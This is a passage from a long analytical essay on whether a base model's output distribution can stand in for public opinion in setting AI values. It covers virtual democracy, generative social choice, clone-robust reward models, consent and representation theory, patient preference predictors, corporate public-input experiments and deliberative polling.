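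Aggregating values therefore requires extrapolation. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) treats alignment as generalising from a sample of person-issue pairs to the preferences of the whole population. A reward model already does this, but it usually combines all the raters' preferences into a single score. Simulated citizens could preserve disagreements and represent people who never work as annotators. For most questions, the realistic alternative is a guess by the developer's staff rather than a referendum, so a simulation only has to be better than that guess.

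How much better the model has to be depends on how much authority it is given. It has the least authority when it supplies only a starting estimate, which people's answers then correct or replace. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) fine-tuned six models on volunteers' choices between policy proposals. Combining the models' predictions with a random sample of people gave a more accurate estimate of the population's preferences than the sample alone. Here, as with the statistical corrections described earlier, real answers limit the harm a bad prediction can do.

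A model has more influence as a search tool that drafts options for people to judge. Its mistakes can keep a good option off the ballot, but people can still reject a bad one. It has the most authority as a proxy voter, because its answer counts as somebody's vote and an error can change the result without anyone noticing.

### Matching a population's answers

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines an aim that seems well suited to base models. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. If 60% of a country supports a wealth tax, such a model supports the tax in 60% of its replies. Sorensen and colleagues suggest pretraining on more text from the target population to improve the match.

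Distributional pluralism aims for a model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does. Its proponents recommend it mainly for simulating populations and testing surveys, and they acknowledge its limits. The model will often express a common opinion even if it is harmful. Someone has to choose the population, and it isn't obvious whose answers a general-purpose chatbot should match. For many open-ended questions, there are no data on how often people give each answer. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls distributional pluralism a descriptive approach, and a description of opinion doesn't by itself determine how a chatbot should reply.

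A reply drawn at random from public opinion would be an odd way to help someone who asks a chatbot about a wealth tax. Sorensen and colleagues describe two alternatives. A steerable model adopts the perspective the user requests, while an "Overton pluralistic" model presents all the reasonable answers together. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains even a small model to do the latter. The user then sees both sides, however many people support each. But somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that one way is to poll people and set a minimum level of support.

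### A lottery over answers

Drawing answers at random makes more sense when a decision has to go one way or the other. In lottery voting, everyone casts a ballot and one ballot drawn at random decides the outcome. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that the share of voters with a given set of preferences is also the probability that a randomly chosen voter has them. So if a model matched the public perfectly, sampling one answer from it would give each outcome the same odds as lottery voting.

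Such a lottery has advantages. If 30% of people always disagree with the other 70%, the minority loses all of 100 separate decisions under majority rule but wins about 30 of them under a lottery. Voters also have no reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome.

The lottery also has serious disadvantages, though. A view held by 1% of people would settle about 100 of every 10,000 decisions, however dangerous it was. The lottery can also miss good compromises. If half the public wants A, half wants B and everyone would be nearly as happy with C, it never picks C.

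Sampling from a model adds problems that a lottery over voters doesn't have. Suppose half the public wants high taxes and high public spending, and the other half wants both to be low. A voter drawn at random would choose one of these two packages. But if a developer samples the answers on taxes and spending separately, half the draws will combine high taxes with low spending or the reverse, which nobody wanted. Also, if the model gives a view held by 30% of the public only 20% of the probability, that view is a third less likely to be drawn than it should be, and there are no ballots to check the result against.

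Drawing representatives by lot, sometimes called lottocracy, differs from sampling answers from a language model because the people chosen can learn about an issue, argue with each other and explain their decision afterwards. Manon Revel's MIT thesis compares lottocracy with systems in which people nominate their own proxies, and examines how each would achieve inclusion, equality and legitimacy.

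### Models of people who took part

In virtual democracy, a model learns each participant's preferences from a set of their choices, then votes on their behalf on later questions. Noothigattu and colleagues built such a system from the Moral Machine data. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of people who would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and estimated how much weight each voter gave to each feature. Because evaluating 1.3 million voters' preferences one by one would take too long in a moving car, they averaged the weights and had the system choose the outcome that scored highest under that average.

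The individual models are probably weak, because each Moral Machine user made only about 14 choices. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters and five options, models that learned from 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84% of the time, and models that learned from 100 did so 92% of the time. On the real data, the averaged model agreed with the separate models in 98% of dilemmas with two options. This result only compares the models with each other, since nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in those dilemmas.

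Averaging can also leave a minority without influence. If 70% of voters give a feature a weight of +1 and 30% give it −1, the average is +0.4, and the system sides with the majority every time that feature decides the matter. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) addresses this criticism, which it credits to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). It keeps each voter's model separate and combines the models' votes with rules meant to give minorities a fair share over a series of decisions. This keeps the main advantage of a lottery without leaving each decision to chance.

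*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that prediction errors also affect which voting rule works best. Suppose 100 voters rank five options, with 55 putting X first and Y second, and 45 putting Y first and X last. X beats Y by 55 to 45. A model of one of the 55 only has to confuse two neighbouring options to reverse X and Y, while a model of one of the 45 would have to confuse the top of the list with the bottom. If six of the 55 models reverse X and Y and none of the 45 do, Y wins by 51 to 49.

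Kahng and colleagues prove that every voting rule in a large family based on pairwise majorities can fail like this. The Borda count is more robust. It gives four points for first place among five options, three for second and none for last, so Y leads X by 345 points to 220 on the voters' true rankings, and six errors are far too few to change that. But even without errors, Borda picks a different winner from majority rule. The proof shows that predicted votes are likely to give the same Borda result as real ones if the gap in points is large enough, but it doesn't address whether Borda's winner is the fairer one.

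The most convincing example of virtual democracy is much smaller. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food with organisations such as food pantries. Over a year, they recruited 23 donors, volunteers, staff members and people from recipient organisations, of whom 15 completed every individual session. The participants chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Lee and colleagues then showed them how each version of their model behaved and had them pick the one that represented them better.

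When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda count. A human dispatcher sees the top recommendations with an explanation. With around 100 choices per person, the models predicted about 90% of participants' choices correctly. Human dispatchers had been sending 70% of donations to 20% of recipient organisations. In tests on past donations, the system spread food more fairly than they had, without making deliveries less efficient.

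Even here, the people who ate the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues left them out partly because the charity had no contact details for them, and relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for them. Nearly all the participants were white. But the researchers know who took part, so they can see who was missing and could recruit those people next time.

Each model in these systems learned from choices that a particular person had made to train it, not from a language model's picture of the public. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) applies the same idea to people who miss a vote, using their past approvals to predict which options they would approve.

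### Drafting statements and writing critiques

Virtual democracy works best when a few measurable features can describe every option. It can't easily handle a question such as what a country's abortion policy should say. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses language models for such questions. Participants describe their views in their own words. A language model then predicts how well any statement would capture a participant's view, and writes new statements that a chosen number of participants should find accurate.

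With 100 participants and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process builds the list one statement at a time, each time choosing a statement that suits 20 of the people who don't yet have one. Fish and colleagues prove that the final list is fair to large groups in a specific sense. If 20 people would all rate some possible statement at, say, 6 or higher, then at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate at 6 or higher. The proof covers every statement anyone could write, but it assumes that the language model makes perfect predictions and writes the best possible statements.

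Fish and colleagues tested their process on people. They collected views on abortion policy from 100 Americans, produced five statements, and matched these to a new, representative sample of 100. Of the new participants, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below the middle of the scale. This is a good result, partly because the judges hadn't supplied the original views. But they were judging how well a statement described their opinions, and that doesn't settle which of the five positions should become law.

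A successor, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), allows statements of different lengths and applies the approach to suggestions for improving a city and to drug reviews.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) let a model take over part of a participant's role. They used records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement the group might agree on, everyone criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write each person's critique from that person's opinion and the draft.

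One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The fine-tuned larger model's critique included the same worry, while the smaller model's only praised the draft. The researchers then replaced either one person's critique or the whole group's with critiques from the models. Participants would have liked the revised statements significantly less when the models weren't fine-tuned, but only slightly less, if at all, when they were.

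These results need some caution, partly because participants never judged the revised statements. Another model estimated how much they would have liked them. Jarrett and colleagues also define a good representative as one that leads to equally good outcomes for the person, which depends on how the process treats that person. They found that unusual critiques tend to have no effect on the mediator's revisions. If someone's objection would have had no effect anyway, a representative that never raises it looks perfect by this definition. In the harder test of replacing the whole group, the larger fine-tuned model did notably better than the others.

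The models' task was also much easier because every person had already written an opinion on the question. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for testing decision procedures before people use them, and say they do not advocate the representatives as substitutes for human accountability.

### Nine copies and one

A base model needs none of this help from participants, but it counts texts rather than people. Suppose one author posts a text in favour of a policy nine times, and another posts a text against it once. A model trained on these ten texts learns a 90 to 10 split, although the two people are evenly divided.

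Deduplication fixes this example unless the first author rewrites the text each time. It can also erase real supporters, as with the form letters described earlier. No filter can reliably distinguish one persistent author from nine people who agree unless the texts are labeled by author. Silicon sampling can correct the size of each group, but within a group, prolific authors still have more influence on what the model learns.

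In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, a voting rule is independent of clones if adding a near-copy of a candidate doesn't change the result. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, apply this principle to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the candidates are the answers that annotators compare. They prove that the standard way of training a reward model isn't robust to clones, because it ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others.

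Ranking descriptions by their average win rate can go wrong when two of them are almost the same. For example, three descriptions of Paris might be about romance, art and food, with 90% of people preferring romance to food, 60% preferring art to romance and 65% preferring art to food. Romance wins 40% of the time against art and 90% against food, an average of 65%, while art averages 62.5%. If a second, almost identical description of art is added, romance is compared with art twice and its average drops to 56.7%. Each art description wins half the time against the other and averages 58.3%, so art now ranks above romance although nobody's preferences have changed.

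Procaccia and colleagues saw the same reversal when they used a language model to write descriptions of Paris and play annotators with different tastes. Their solution weights each answer by how different it is from the rest, so near-copies share the weight of one answer. With this change, the rewards stayed about the same when they added near-copies. They don't know how common near-copies are in real training data, and their proofs assume many comparisons between every pair of answers.

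This protects against duplicate candidates, but the nine posts in the first example are more like duplicate ballots. If a developer gave similar texts in a corpus a shared weight, the nine copies would together count once, but so would nine people who independently reached the same view. Taken to its limit, the method gives every distinct opinion equal weight, however many people hold it. That makes sense for a list of options, where a second copy adds nothing, but a vote is supposed to count how many people support each option.

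Procaccia and colleagues also prove that if the data doesn't record who made each comparison, an algorithm can end up arbitrarily far from the population's average rewards, even with unlimited comparisons. This can happen with only two annotators and two answers.

### Which uses need a base model?

Most of these proposals depend on people who took part, and only one needs the base model's distribution itself.

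| Use | What people have to supply | What a base model's distribution adds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | A random sample of answers to correct it | Little for overall percentages, which capable post-trained models often state more accurately |
| Drafting statements | Their views, and a verdict on the drafts | Perhaps more varied drafts |
| Virtual democracy | Choices made for the purpose | Nothing |
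| Digital representatives | Their opinions, and real critiques for training | A starting point for fine-tuning |
| Lottery over a model's answers | A survey to check the odds | The odds themselves |

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that pluralistic alignment should rest on identifiable human evidence and that developers should state whose judgments define success. They can meet that standard with virtual democracy or generative social choice, but not with a base model's unconditioned distribution, which mixes an unknown set of writers in unknown proportions.

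Data from identified people mainly relieve one of the two shortages that motivated the use of simulated citizens. Once someone has made 100 choices about food donations, a model can apply their preferences to thousands of later donations. But it can't predict much about people who never took part, and recruiting them is slow, as the year spent on 23 people in Pittsburgh shows. A base model seems to offer answers for everyone on every question, but where there are no human answers to compare them with, nobody can tell whether they are better than the developer's guess.

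Base models can still reasonably be used early in the process to suggest positions that a small group of participants might not think of, which the participants can then accept or reject. Giving the model a vote is harder to defend. The food charity's participants at least examined the models that would vote for them and chose between them, whereas people whose posts end up in a corpus have usually done neither.

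## Does appearing in a corpus amount to consent or representation?

Nobody asked the people whose writing is in a pretraining corpus whether it could help decide an AI system's values. Supporters of using a base model's distribution this way have to argue either that these writers consented in some less obvious way or that the distribution can represent the public without the writers' consent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats consent as one person's agreement to something another person will do, under a particular description. A patient who lets a nurse draw blood to check her cholesterol hasn't agreed to a genetic study of the sample. Her agreement is valid only if she knows what is at issue, acts voluntarily and could refuse without unbearable consequences. Those consequences matter most when the person asking for consent has imposed them. A patient can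 validly consent to an unpleasant drug even if she would die without it, because her doctor didn't create the danger.

### Training and voting

Writers on the web could consent to two different uses of their text, as training data for a model and as a vote on how AI systems should behave.

Some writers may have agreed to training, since most people post freely and a forum's terms of service may let its owner license posts to AI developers. But a blogger in 2012 could not have known about models that didn't exist yet. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, so even then many people had little idea what they would be agreeing to.

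Refusing to be included is also hard. People who post on someone else's site don't control its robots.txt file, and if they leave a platform over its terms, they may lose touch with friends or customers. Participants in medical research can withdraw at any point, but people who delete a post don't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

A lack of consent doesn't settle whether developers may train on public text. Some countries allow doctors to take organs from dead people who never registered an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders can justify this policy without calling it consent if they show that other values, such as the huge benefit to recipients, outweigh the right to be asked. Developers could make a similar case for training, perhaps while offering writers payment or an easy way to opt out.

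The case for treating the same text as votes is much weaker, because hardly any of the people who wrote it knew it might be counted that way. They wrote to amuse friends, sell products or win arguments, and some were quoting opinions they rejected. Even when writers agreed to training, that agreement did not cover voting, just as the patient's did not cover a genetic study.

If people knew in advance that their text would be used to measure public opinion, they could write it as a deliberate vote, but those with the strongest views could then post them thousands of times. The text would also become a worse record of what people ordinarily think.

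### Substitutes for express consent

Political philosophers face a similar problem with governments, since few citizens have expressly agreed to be governed. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), Locke answered that people consent tacitly when they enjoy any part of a government's territory, even if they only travel on its roads. By analogy, someone who uses the public web might tacitly accept what others do with public text.

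But Locke thought tacit consent only obliged people to obey a society's laws while they stayed there. To become members, they had to make an express promise. So even on this theory, using the web might oblige people to follow its rules, but it wouldn't make them part of an electorate. Locke's tacit subjects could also end their obligation by leaving, but people can't leave a model that has already been trained on their text.

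In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume argued that people can't consent tacitly unless they believe the matter depends on their choice. He compared a poor peasant who stays in his country to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who must obey the captain or leap into the ocean. Staying off the web is far less drastic than leaping into the ocean, but people who had never heard of language models didn't know they had a choice, just as the sleeping man didn't. Silence can express consent where a convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient doesn't protest as a nurse approaches with a syringe, but no convention treats posting a comment as voting.

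Hume based government's authority on society's need for order rather than on consent. A supporter of simulated opinion could similarly argue that AI systems need some values and that nobody can ask everyone about everything. But this is an argument from usefulness, so simulated opinion would have to work better than alternatives such as polls and elected bodies.

Hypothetical consent seems better suited to a language model, which can predict what people would say if asked, but Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He was replying to John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own tastes, talents or ambitions. In Dworkin's example, two poker players find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, and says the other would have agreed before the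 game to do so if this happened. If that rule is fair, its fairness is a reason to follow it, and the imagined agreement gives no further reason.

Dworkin also imagines an owner who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. The owner's willingness to sell on Monday doesn't make it fair for a court to force a sale at that price on Wednesday. A model's training text has a cutoff date, so even a perfect prediction from it may describe what people would have accepted before that date rather than what they would accept now.

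Rawls argued that the imagined agreement matters because we accept the conditions under which people make it. For example, people who don't know their own talents can't choose principles that favor those talents. But a base model's training text comes from people who knew their income, religion and party, and persona prompts supply the facts that Rawls withholds. A developer could tell a model to reason without those facts, but any authority its answers had would then come from the quality of its arguments rather than from how often it gave each answer.

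The philosopher David Estlund proposed another substitute, normative consent, in *Democratic Authority*. If it would be wrong for people to refuse someone's authority, they are bound by it even if they do refuse. After a plane crash, for example, a passenger must follow a flight attendant's order to help the injured even if the passenger doesn't accept the attendant's authority.

A model could at most predict how many people would refuse to let simulated opinion count, and that number wouldn't show that refusing is wrong. Even if the model correctly predicted that 95% of people would agree, the other 5% might still be entitled to refuse. It's hard to see why they would have a duty to accept a simulation when developers could ask people instead.

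### Resembling people and answering to them

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of "representation". Representatives can resemble the people they represent, as a good sample resembles a population. People can also authorise representatives to act for them and hold them to account afterwards. A 60-year-old lawyer can represent a district of young factory workers who elected her, but a worker who shares all their opinions can't sign an agreement for them if nobody chose him.

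A simulation whose percentages perfectly matched the public's would still only resemble the public. Nobody would have appointed it, and voters couldn't dismiss it after a bad decision.

A base model's distribution would fall short of Pitkin's account of representation, which *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) quotes as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". A model doesn't respond when people change their minds after its training ends. Frequent retraining would shorten the delay, but the people concerned still couldn't demand a correction.

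Supporters can reply that this standard would rule out respectable institutions too. Most Americans never authorised the 5,166 people who answered Pew's August survey to speak for them. Most citizens also never authorise the members of citizens' assemblies, who are ordinary people drawn by lot to study an issue and recommend a policy.

The reply is partly right, because no institution can be expected to get everyone's consent. Locke thought that illness and business would always keep many people away from a public assembly, so a society that needed everyone's consent for each decision would soon collapse. He thought the majority should decide, but only among people who had each agreed to join the society.

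Polls and assemblies have advantages over a base model's distribution. Poll respondents speak for themselves and can decline to answer, and their answers are usually only advisory. Assembly members deliberate before making recommendations, which usually take effect only if people with the authority to decide accept them. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended more liberal abortion laws in 2017, but the constitution was amended only after voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

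An elected parliament could also vote, after an open debate, to consult a simulation on certain questions. The simulation would then have some authority, but that authority would come from the vote. Parliament could give the same role to a less accurate model or take it away from a perfectly accurate one, so a close match with public opinion would be neither necessary nor sufficient for that authority.

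### Patients who cannot answer

The closest worked-out debate about acting on predicted wishes is in medicine. When patients can't decide, doctors often ask a relative to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard known as substituted judgment. Most people leave no written instructions, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and relatives often guess wrong. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found errors in about a third of cases.

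In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient would prefer from characteristics such as age, religion and education. The method resembles silicon sampling, except that it predicts one person's choice and learns from people who answered questions about the decision at issue.

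Critics object that such a predictor relies on statistics alone. If 70% of patients with a certain profile would refuse a ventilator, the predictor would recommend against one for all of them, including the 30% who would want it. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* calls this a threat to autonomy, because treatment should reflect a patient's own values rather than correlations with race, age or economic status.

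*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a personalised version to answer such criticism, with a language model fine-tuned on a patient's digital footprint, such as social media posts. This replaces group statistics with evidence about the individual, but it brings back the problem of consent, since posts meant for friends would be used to help decide whether to keep the patient alive. A healthy person could solve that problem by approving this use in advance.

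The objection from bare statistics has less force against a simulated poll. If 70% of a population holds a view, a figure of 70% is correct and nobody receives the wrong treatment because of it, though the figure still doesn't give any member of the population a say.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the answer should settle the treatment. A good model could help with the factual question. The usual support for the moral claim, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, is that following the prediction respects the autonomy patients had before they lost the capacity to decide. Dworkin also accepts that hypothetical consent matters when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion at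 that moment, he loses nothing by not being asked.

Doctors must ask for consent when patients are able to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers patients who refuse a treatment that a highly reliable algorithm predicts they would later be glad they had. Under the usual rules of informed consent, doctors must respect the refusal.

Most of the public can answer too. Developers can't ask everyone about every question, but they can ask a sample about the important ones and ask people whether they want a simulation to handle the rest. The analogy to patients works better for people who can't reply, such as the dead. Even then, treatment mainly affects the patient, while an AI system's values affect everyone who uses it, so one person's predicted wishes can't settle the matter for others.

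### When simulations replace participants

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with generative AI, including *Out of One, Many*. Thirteen came from papers and technical reports, and three from commercial products. Fourteen cited greater speed or scale as a benefit, eight lower costs, eight more diverse data, and six protecting people from harm.

Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing human participants with a model defeats much of the purpose of participation, which should give people power over a project as well as collect their data. Human participants can withhold data, quit, complain, or report unethical conduct to a regulator or journalist. If a model takes their place, they lose these powers and the developer gains control, however accurate the model is. Agnew and colleagues consider this especially serious when researchers simulate marginalised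 groups for the sake of diversity, since those groups remain excluded.

The charge depends on what would have happened without the simulation. A researcher who tries out draft questions on a model before a survey displaces few people, if any. Some of the proposals would replace paid annotators, who already have little say over what a company does with their work. But a cheap substitute can become a reason not to fund real participation, especially for groups that are expensive to reach. Agnew and colleagues accept that some people may want to give up their role, and say that an inclusive process would include asking them.

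In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people help divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. Participants spoke for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent interview them and then speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for speaking in person, 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. By this measure, having an agent closed about half the gap between the single AI and speaking in person. Anthis and colleagues report a larger share, 68%, from a separate satisfaction questionnaire. On fairness, having an agent and speaking in person did not differ significantly. But no participants took part in a discussion with other humans, and they were evenly split when asked to compare such a discussion with having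 an agent.

An agent's influence also depended on things that should not affect a person's say. In 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people, agents told to write longer messages or be less cooperative moved the result closer to their person's preferences. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on any of the four other models. In the human study, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

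Political campaigns face a similar choice with synthetic voters, simulated people on whom a party can test its messages. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), Allen Porter writes that the problem with a synthetic voter's answer is that "no voter actually gave it", whether or not the answer is wrong. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes guidelines for parties that Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab worked on. The guidelines advise against using simulated focus groups to learn how people make sense of politics. Parties may use them for low-risk purposes such as internal brainstorming, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance.

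Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, told Karpas she worries about leaders using AI to learn what the public thinks and then reflecting it back to the public. If that happened, a later poll might seem to confirm the simulation because people had adopted the opinions politicians attributed to them.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) simulated participants using profiles from the first survey in South Korea's public deliberation on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors, and concluded that its results are a reason not to let them stand in for a public in policy decisions. A compromise is to base predictions on what people have agreed to say. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that uses interviews with real people to predict support for new policies and shows users the reasons behind each position.

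### What happened when companies asked people

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. Anthropic did so with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research organisation, in the experiment that Huang and colleagues describe. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise by OpenAI about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

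| | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 American adults | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries |
| What they did | Submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on statements | Ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices |
| Who turned this into rules | Researchers, using a formula and their own editing | Researchers and AI models, followed by internal review |
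| Comparison with the company's own rules | About 50% overlap in ideas | About 80% agreement with a model's reading of the rules |

The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's rules were closer to public opinion.

Huang and colleagues told participants in the Anthropic experiment that their answers would produce rules for training a chatbot, so participants knew how their answers would be used, unlike people whose writing ends up in a corpus. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, which left 275, and sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and kept those that scored about 0.72 or higher.

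A statement needed more than majority support under this formula, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement. Roughly three-quarters of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement could reach the 0.72 threshold only if at least 72% of each group agreed. The formula did not give smaller minorities within the two groups the same protection. The researchers chose the threshold so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's.

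Participants emphasized both impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic had. The experiment produced a test model rather than a product, and its later influence seems to have been small. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024) mentions adding one principle from this research, about respect for disability rights.

OpenAI's participants didn't read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, then compared the model's rankings with the participants'. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check the final proposals with participants, and it acknowledges that a heavily automated process may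 not offer enough legitimacy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in.

Neither exercise gave the public control. About 1,000 people took part in each, and the companies decided what to do with the results. But the participants chose to take part and could object to particular behaviour. Outsiders can also compare what the participants said with what the companies did.

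In the Anthropic experiment, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one written from the participants' statements and the other by Anthropic. Unexpectedly, the model with the public's constitution matched the opinions of every American political group on OpinionQA slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of its principles about impartiality, which came from the participants' request for an unbiased chatbot.

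## If the distribution matched public opinion exactly, should an AI follow it?

If a base model's distribution matched the public's answers exactly, on every question and for every group, a developer could use it to find out, for example, how many refugees people say their country should admit. The developer still wouldn't know what people would say after hearing the arguments and thinking them over, or how many refugees the country ought to admit. An AI system that simply follows the distribution treats people's current answers as if they settled both questions.

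### What people say

Survey answers are often less settled than they look. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) examined how Americans' political answers changed over time. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, their answers on some issues varied so much over two and four years that people seemed to choose almost at random. In 1970 Converse called these unstable views "non-attitudes". Even in interviews a few months apart, typically only about half of the public gives the same answer both times.

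A poll's overall result can hide this. Suppose 20% of people firmly support a policy, 10% firmly oppose it, and 70% have no view and pick an answer at random. Every large poll will then show about 55% in favour (20% plus half of 70%), which looks like a settled opinion. A model that matched this result exactly would mostly be reproducing guesses. It would also hide that people with a real view support the policy by two to one.

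Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) gives a more generous explanation. It assumes that most people are conflicted over most political issues and base their answers on whatever ideas come to mind first. Someone who thinks of refugees as victims of war one day and as competition for housing the next can give two different answers without having changed their mind. This would also explain why trivial changes to a questionnaire can change the results.

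On this theory, the answers reflect things people care about, but the percentages are hard to interpret. A 60/40 split could mean that 60% of people are firmly in favour and 40% firmly against, or that everyone is torn and says yes six times out of ten. Overruling the minority would do much more harm in the first case, but the distribution is the same in both. If two wordings of a question produce different percentages, a perfect model would match both, so the developer would still have to choose which one the AI should follow.

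But attitudes are fairly stable on average over the long term, and some people hold steady views on any given issue. Zaller later wrote that his theory had overstated the importance of opinions people pick up from political elites. He thought it had understated the force of opinions that elites can't easily shape and that people may be unable to express in a survey. A model that matched every survey answer could still miss those opinions.

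In 1948 the American sociologist Herbert Blumer objected that polls count isolated individuals, whereas opinion forms through groups. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Public opinion*, he saw a public as the people discussing an issue at a given time. He thought polls couldn't measure public opinion because these people take part to different degrees.

In one respect, a pretraining corpus is closer than a poll to Blumer's idea of the public, because it records discussion and contains more text from people who take part more. A supporter of base models could therefore argue that matching a poll is the wrong goal. But Blumer was describing how opinion forms, and the fact that some people have more influence doesn't show that an AI system should give them more. Verba, by contrast, admired surveys because they give everyone an equal voice.

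### What people would say after reflection

Deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, measures how opinions change when people have time and help to think. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a long weekend in September 2019 when 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas. They had already answered a questionnaire on 47 policy proposals. Organisers gave them briefing materials that experts with opposing views had checked, and moderators led discussions in groups of about 13. The groups also questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another.

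At the end, participants answered the same questions again in confidence. The organisers didn't ask for a vote or a consensus, because they wanted to limit the pressure to go along with the group. Another 844 voters answered both questionnaires without attending.

Republican support for reducing the number of refugees allowed to resettle in the country fell from 65% before the event to 34% afterwards. Democratic opposition to the same proposal rose from 58% to 75%, while views in the comparison group hardly changed. But discussion didn't bring the parties closer on the Green New Deal, a plan for major investment in infrastructure and renewable energy.

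A model that matched the first questionnaire perfectly would have been wrong by 31 points about what Republicans thought after the weekend. Adding a briefing paper to a persona prompt might not close that gap. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received information without discussion changed their opinions little or not at all.

One reason to prefer the later answers is that people gave them after hearing both sides. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change in deliberation to people taking up well-reasoned arguments, which suggests they aren't just conforming. But the changes in Dallas don't seem to have lasted. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) describes attitudes moderating in the short run and includes a question for readers about why people ultimately went back to their old views. Participants may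 have gone home to hearing mostly one side again, or the unusual setting may have caused part of the original change.

Considered opinion also depends on who writes the briefing papers and picks the experts, though outsiders can inspect those choices and participants can complain about them. But even a perfectly run deliberation would show only what people believe after careful thought, which can still be wrong.

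### From what people think to what is right

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built a system that turns common moral opinion into moral verdicts. They trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, compiled from crowdsourced datasets. A user could type "killing a bear" and get the answer that it's wrong, then add "to save a child" and get the answer that it's okay.

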